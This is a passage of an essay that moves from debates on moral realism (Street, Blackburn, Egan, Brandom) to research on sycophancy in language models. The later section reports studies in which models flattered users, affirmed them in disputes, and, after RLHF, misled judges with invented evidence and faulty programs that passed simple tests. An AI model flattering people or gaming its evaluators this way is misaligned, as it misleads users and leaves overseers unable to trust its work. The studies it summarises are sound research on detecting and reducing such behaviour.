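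Realism is also a common view among philosophers. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 62 percent of respondents accepted or leaned toward moral realism and 26 percent toward anti-realism (Bourget and Chalmers, *Philosophers on Philosophy*, 2023). If realism is true, though, philosophers' agreement isn't what makes it true.

Opponents of moral realism ask how people could know moral facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Sharon Street argues that evolution has strongly influenced what people value, such as the welfare of their own children. If this influence had nothing to do with independent moral truths, people's values would match those truths only by a remarkable coincidence. Realists could say that evolution favoured ancestors who detected the truths, but biologists have a simpler explanation, that caring for children leaves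 more descendants whether or not it is morally right. Street concludes that moral truth depends on people's attitudes. Realists can reply that evolution gave people a general ability to reason, which they then used to discover moral truths, as they did with advanced mathematics. Street would answer that moral reasoning has to start from values people already hold, and evolution influenced those too.

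Most philosophers who tie morality to attitudes appeal to the attitudes people would have if they were better informed and more consistent, so on their view a whole community can be wrong. Slaveholding societies, for example, could be wrong by this test because they relied on false beliefs about the people they enslaved and ignored what those people said.

The two sides therefore agree about many historical cases but disagree about an imagined community that knows all the facts, has consistent values, has listened to everyone, and still approves of cruelty. Realists say this community is mistaken. Street accepts the opposite conclusion about an imagined individual, a perfectly consistent Caligula who values torturing people above everything else. She thinks he makes no mistake about what he has reason to do, although she also thinks real people are very unlike him. Many readers will find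 this hard to accept, but realists still have to explain how anyone could know that Caligula is wrong.

Blackburn, who objected to Kripke's account of rules, takes an intermediate position. He thinks that moral judgments express attitudes, but that people can still say cruelty would be wrong even if everyone approved of it. When they say this, they are expressing disapproval of cruelty, including cruelty in that imagined situation. In his view, a person can also admit that her moral views may be mistaken, meaning that she might give them up if her outlook changed in a way she would regard as an improvement.

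Andy Egan objected in *Quasi-Realism and Fundamental Moral Error* (2007) that this treats the speaker differently from everyone else. If one of her views would survive every such improvement, she can't make sense of the idea that it is mistaken, though she can still think that other people's most stable views are mistaken. If the objection succeeds, it also applies to a community. Its members could call another fully reflective community wrong, but they couldn't suppose that their own final view was wrong.

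Brandom's theory doesn't settle whether a whole community can be wrong. He deliberately kept the words "morality" and "ethics" out of *Making It Explicit*. In a reply to Habermas, he wrote that commitments to act don't answer to independent facts the way beliefs typically do, but that moral claims should answer both to people's practical commitments and to objective facts. He also left open whether any norms exist independently of attitudes, an idea he didn't defend but didn't find obviously incoherent.

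Brandom described two very different moral theories that would fit his book. In the first, moral reasons share no feature that distinguishes them from other good reasons to act. The second would be based on commitments that everyone takes on simply by giving and asking for reasons, such as a commitment to recognise other speakers. If such commitments exist, a community that refused to listen to some of its members could be violating one even if no member acknowledged it. The whole community could then be morally wrong by a standard that came from its own practice of reasoning.

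### When approval and correctness come apart

Studies of language models provide much clearer evidence about factual mistakes, because researchers can check the answers. Several examine *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic analysed existing human preference data and found that agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer a rater would choose. In a further test using 266 misconceptions, people usually preferred a truthful correction to a convincing answer that agreed with the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions they chose the sycophantic answer more than a third of the time.

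A confident tone can also mislead raters. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) compared ordinary raters' reports of factual errors with more careful checks and found that raters tended to miss more errors when an answer sounded assertive.

Training can make this problem worse. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three to ten minutes to judge each of a model's answers to questions about long passages or solutions to programming problems. After the model was trained on human feedback, judges accepted its work more often, but it was no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. The model had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs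 that passed the judges' simple tests.

A simplified calculation shows why this looks like progress to a developer who measures only approval. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and raters approve 80 percent of the correct ones and 41 percent of the wrong ones. The overall approval rate is 60.5 percent. If training makes the wrong answers more persuasive, so that raters approve 65 percent of them, the overall rate rises to 72.5 percent even though half the answers are still wrong.

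These raters made mistakes by a standard they accepted. The researchers asked them whether the answers were correct, and a rater who accepted an invented quotation would presumably change her judgment if someone showed her the real passage. Even Wright's 1980 account counts this as an error, so the experiments don't refute that account. They show that raters' quick approval is a poor guide to what they would agree on after checking.

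The same problem reached ordinary users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this had weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Most pre-release tests looked good, and the few users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, which it later wrote was the wrong decision.

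Users had liked individual answers without seeing how their approval would change the model. Someone can enjoy a compliment on her business plan and still not want an assistant that compliments every plan. When OpenAI announced GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5 percent to less than 6 percent on prompts designed to provoke them. The company ran this test itself, but the result suggests that developers can reduce sycophancy if they measure it.

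The problem persisted on harder tasks. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) altered problems from recent mathematics competitions so that the statements to be proved were false. GPT-5, the best model they tested, accepted the false statement 29 percent of the time. Models have since become much better at mathematics and may now make this mistake less often. The study also doesn't show that raters caused the failures, since a model may not notice that a statement is false.

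In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that, across 11 models, AI systems affirmed users' actions in personal conflicts 49 percent more often than people did. They also used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum's consensus was that the writer was, the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time.

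In experiments with more than 2,400 people, participants who received sycophantic answers about their disputes became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these answers as better, trusted the model more, and were more willing to use it again. Training on their ratings would therefore have rewarded the model for making their disputes harder to resolve. Many of them would probably accept that this was a bad result, since people who ask for advice about a quarrel with a friend often want to stay friends.

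For the Reddit posts, however, the researchers measured models against other people's judgment. The results show that models often side with users against a crowd of strangers, but they don't show that the crowd was right. If nearly everyone on the forum had a mistaken view about what adult children owe their parents, a model that shared the mistake would score well. Researchers can identify a false proof without asking how many people accept it, but they have no comparable check for a moral judgment.

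They could still give the crowd more facts, more time, and the other side of each story. If its verdicts changed, that would be evidence the first ones were premature. If they stayed the same, realists would say the crowd might still be wrong, while those who tie morality to reflective attitudes would doubt that there was anything left for it to be wrong about.
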